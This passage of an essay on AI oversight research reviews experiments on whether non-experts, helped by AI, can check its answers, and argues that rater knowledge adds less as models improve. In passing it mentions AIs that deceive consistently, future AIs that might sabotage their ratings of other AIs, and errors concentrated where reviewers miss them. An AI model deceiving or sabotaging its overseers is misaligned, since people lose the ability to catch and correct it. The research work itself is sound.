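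Participants were right 55% of the time at first, so they knew about 10% of the answers after correcting for guessing. If they had answered those questions themselves and deferred to the AI on the rest, they would have scored 77.5%. They actually scored 71%, significantly less than the 75% the AI scored when the researchers asked it directly (p = 0.007), so they would have done better by always choosing the AI's direct answers.

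According to the published counts, participants lost accuracy on the questions that the AI had got right. They answered only about 82% of these correctly, which lowered the group's score by 13 points compared with copying the AI. Each participant also saw one question that the AI had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly, which raised the score by 9 points.

Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations. In 20, the AI gave a different answer from before and supported the right one. Only one participant reported having known the answer already. In 40 conversations, participants caught the AI contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from what it told them, or both. People can therefore sometimes correct an AI on a subject they don't know, and here they did so on about a fifth of the questions it had got wrong. The same methods may also have led them to reject good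 answers. Looking for contradictions also won't expose an AI that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

Reading both arguments seemed to help people on the question the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how much they improved from their first answers.

The second experiment gave people more time and better tools. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers who had made a serious effort on a shorter version of the task, and asked each to answer 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a first opinion, read an answer written by GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4 to help people check its answer. A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing any AI output.

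| Group | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|
| AI answer and research guidance | 73% | 6 points |
| AI answer only | 74% | 4 points |
| No AI | 73% | 12 points |

The guidance made no significant difference (p = 0.19), perhaps because much of it was poor. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to help a non-expert. The AI's answer didn't seem to help either, although ten people are too few for a precise comparison and the researchers hadn't assigned them at random.

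Participants who worked without AI were right 73% of the time, which suggests that web research could settle about 46% of the questions. If the participants with AI had found those answers and copied the AI on the rest, they would have scored about 86%. Instead, nearly all of them scored close to the AI's 75%. After their research, they were on average more confident in the AI's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

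The order of events may have mattered. Bowman and colleagues' raters could decide whether they knew an answer before asking the assistant anything, while the freelancers read the AI's case before they began their research. Freelancers who had already accepted a wrong answer by then benefited little from being able to find the right one.

These experiments don't prove that knowledge explains the earlier success, because the raters also had different amounts of practice and feedback. Bowman and colleagues' raters had 100 practice questions and learned the right answer each time, whereas Recchia and colleagues' first group had four practice questions and no feedback. But the later results show that people can talk to an AI at length, or research its claims for 20 minutes, without becoming more accurate than the AI.

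### Human knowledge as part of oversight

Defenders of the 2022 result can reply that it is fine to use what raters know, because real supervisors also have relevant knowledge, and an oversight method that adds this knowledge to the AI's is better than one that doesn't use it.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence for this. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, built an AI fact-checker and tested it on 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. The AI was right 87.7% of the time. People recruited online, who could search the web, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

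Jain and colleagues had the AI check each sentence up to 50 times and used the share of attempts that agreed as a measure of its confidence. On the 280 sentences where this share was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy overall. This was 1.6 points higher than the AI alone, which equals the humans' 10.8-point lead multiplied by the 15% of sentences they judged. The gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold for giving some of the best results on these same sentences, but a range of other thresholds also beat the AI.

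Showing people the AI's search results and quotations, without its verdict or reasoning, raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. Some of this rise may have come from practice, because the raters in this round could include people from earlier rounds. In the last round, experienced raters with no AI help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%. By then, showing them the quotations no longer helped, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

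Here people contributed something the AI lacked, and the researchers knew where to use it. The experiment doesn't separate what people already knew from what they found online. That distinction matters little for checking facts about as difficult as these, but it matters more for predicting whether people could help check harder ones.

A high final score can also come largely from what a judge already knew. In an experiment by Carro and colleagues with AI judges, GPT-5.2 chose the right statement 84.8% of the time before reading a debate and 90.4% afterward, a gain of less than 6 points. Another judge, Claude Sonnet 4, fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Without a record of its first answers, its final score might have looked like a success.

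### A shrinking contribution

In the simple model, raters' knowledge adds *k*(1 − *a*) to the AI's accuracy, so it adds less as the AI improves. MMLU raters with *k* = 0.43 would add 18 points to the accuracy of an assistant that is right 57% of the time, but only 2 points to that of one that is right 95% of the time.

Models have already improved by about that much on harder questions. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 scored 39% on the GPQA science questions in November 2023, against an expert baseline of 70%, and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. With a *k* of about 0.12, the skilled non-experts who tried these questions would add about 7 points to GPT-4's score but only 1 to GPT-5.2's. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page listed a top score of 95.45% on the more reliable subset in September 2026. The company no longer runs the test on new models because scores are so close to the maximum.

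A small gain in percentage points could still matter a great deal if each mistake has serious consequences. In the model, raters catch the same share of the AI's errors however accurate it becomes, so raters with *k* = 0.43 would correct 43% of the mistakes of an AI that is wrong 5% of the time.

But that share will probably fall as models improve, because they are likely to stop making mistakes that ordinary people would notice before they stop making obscure ones. Training could strengthen this tendency. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which considers using AI agents to do safety research, argues that optimisation concentrates an AI's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. If raters knew the answer to only 10% of the questions that the 95%-accurate AI got wrong, they would add half a percentage point to its accuracy.

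Jain and colleagues agree that people's contribution will change, and call complementarity "a moving target". They expect people to remain necessary for other reasons. People have the final say on what they want, so an AI can't replace them as a source of information about human preferences. Future AI systems might also deliberately sabotage their ratings of other AIs. These are strong arguments for keeping people involved, but they don't show that people could spot a false claim on a subject they don't understand.

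Sandwiching is no longer possible once models surpass every expert. Cotra thought that methods that had worked in several subjects, and for people at several levels of ability, would probably still work when models became slightly better than the best humans. This is reasonable to expect of a method that helps people test an AI's claims, but not of a gain that comes from answering or deferring, because that gain shrinks in proportion to *k*.

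Researchers could tell whether gains came from the oversight method or from what raters already knew by testing the same method on raters who know different amounts. If the method helps people check claims, raters should still beat the AI when *k* is close to zero. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, *k* was about 0.1, and the raters did worse than the AI alone.
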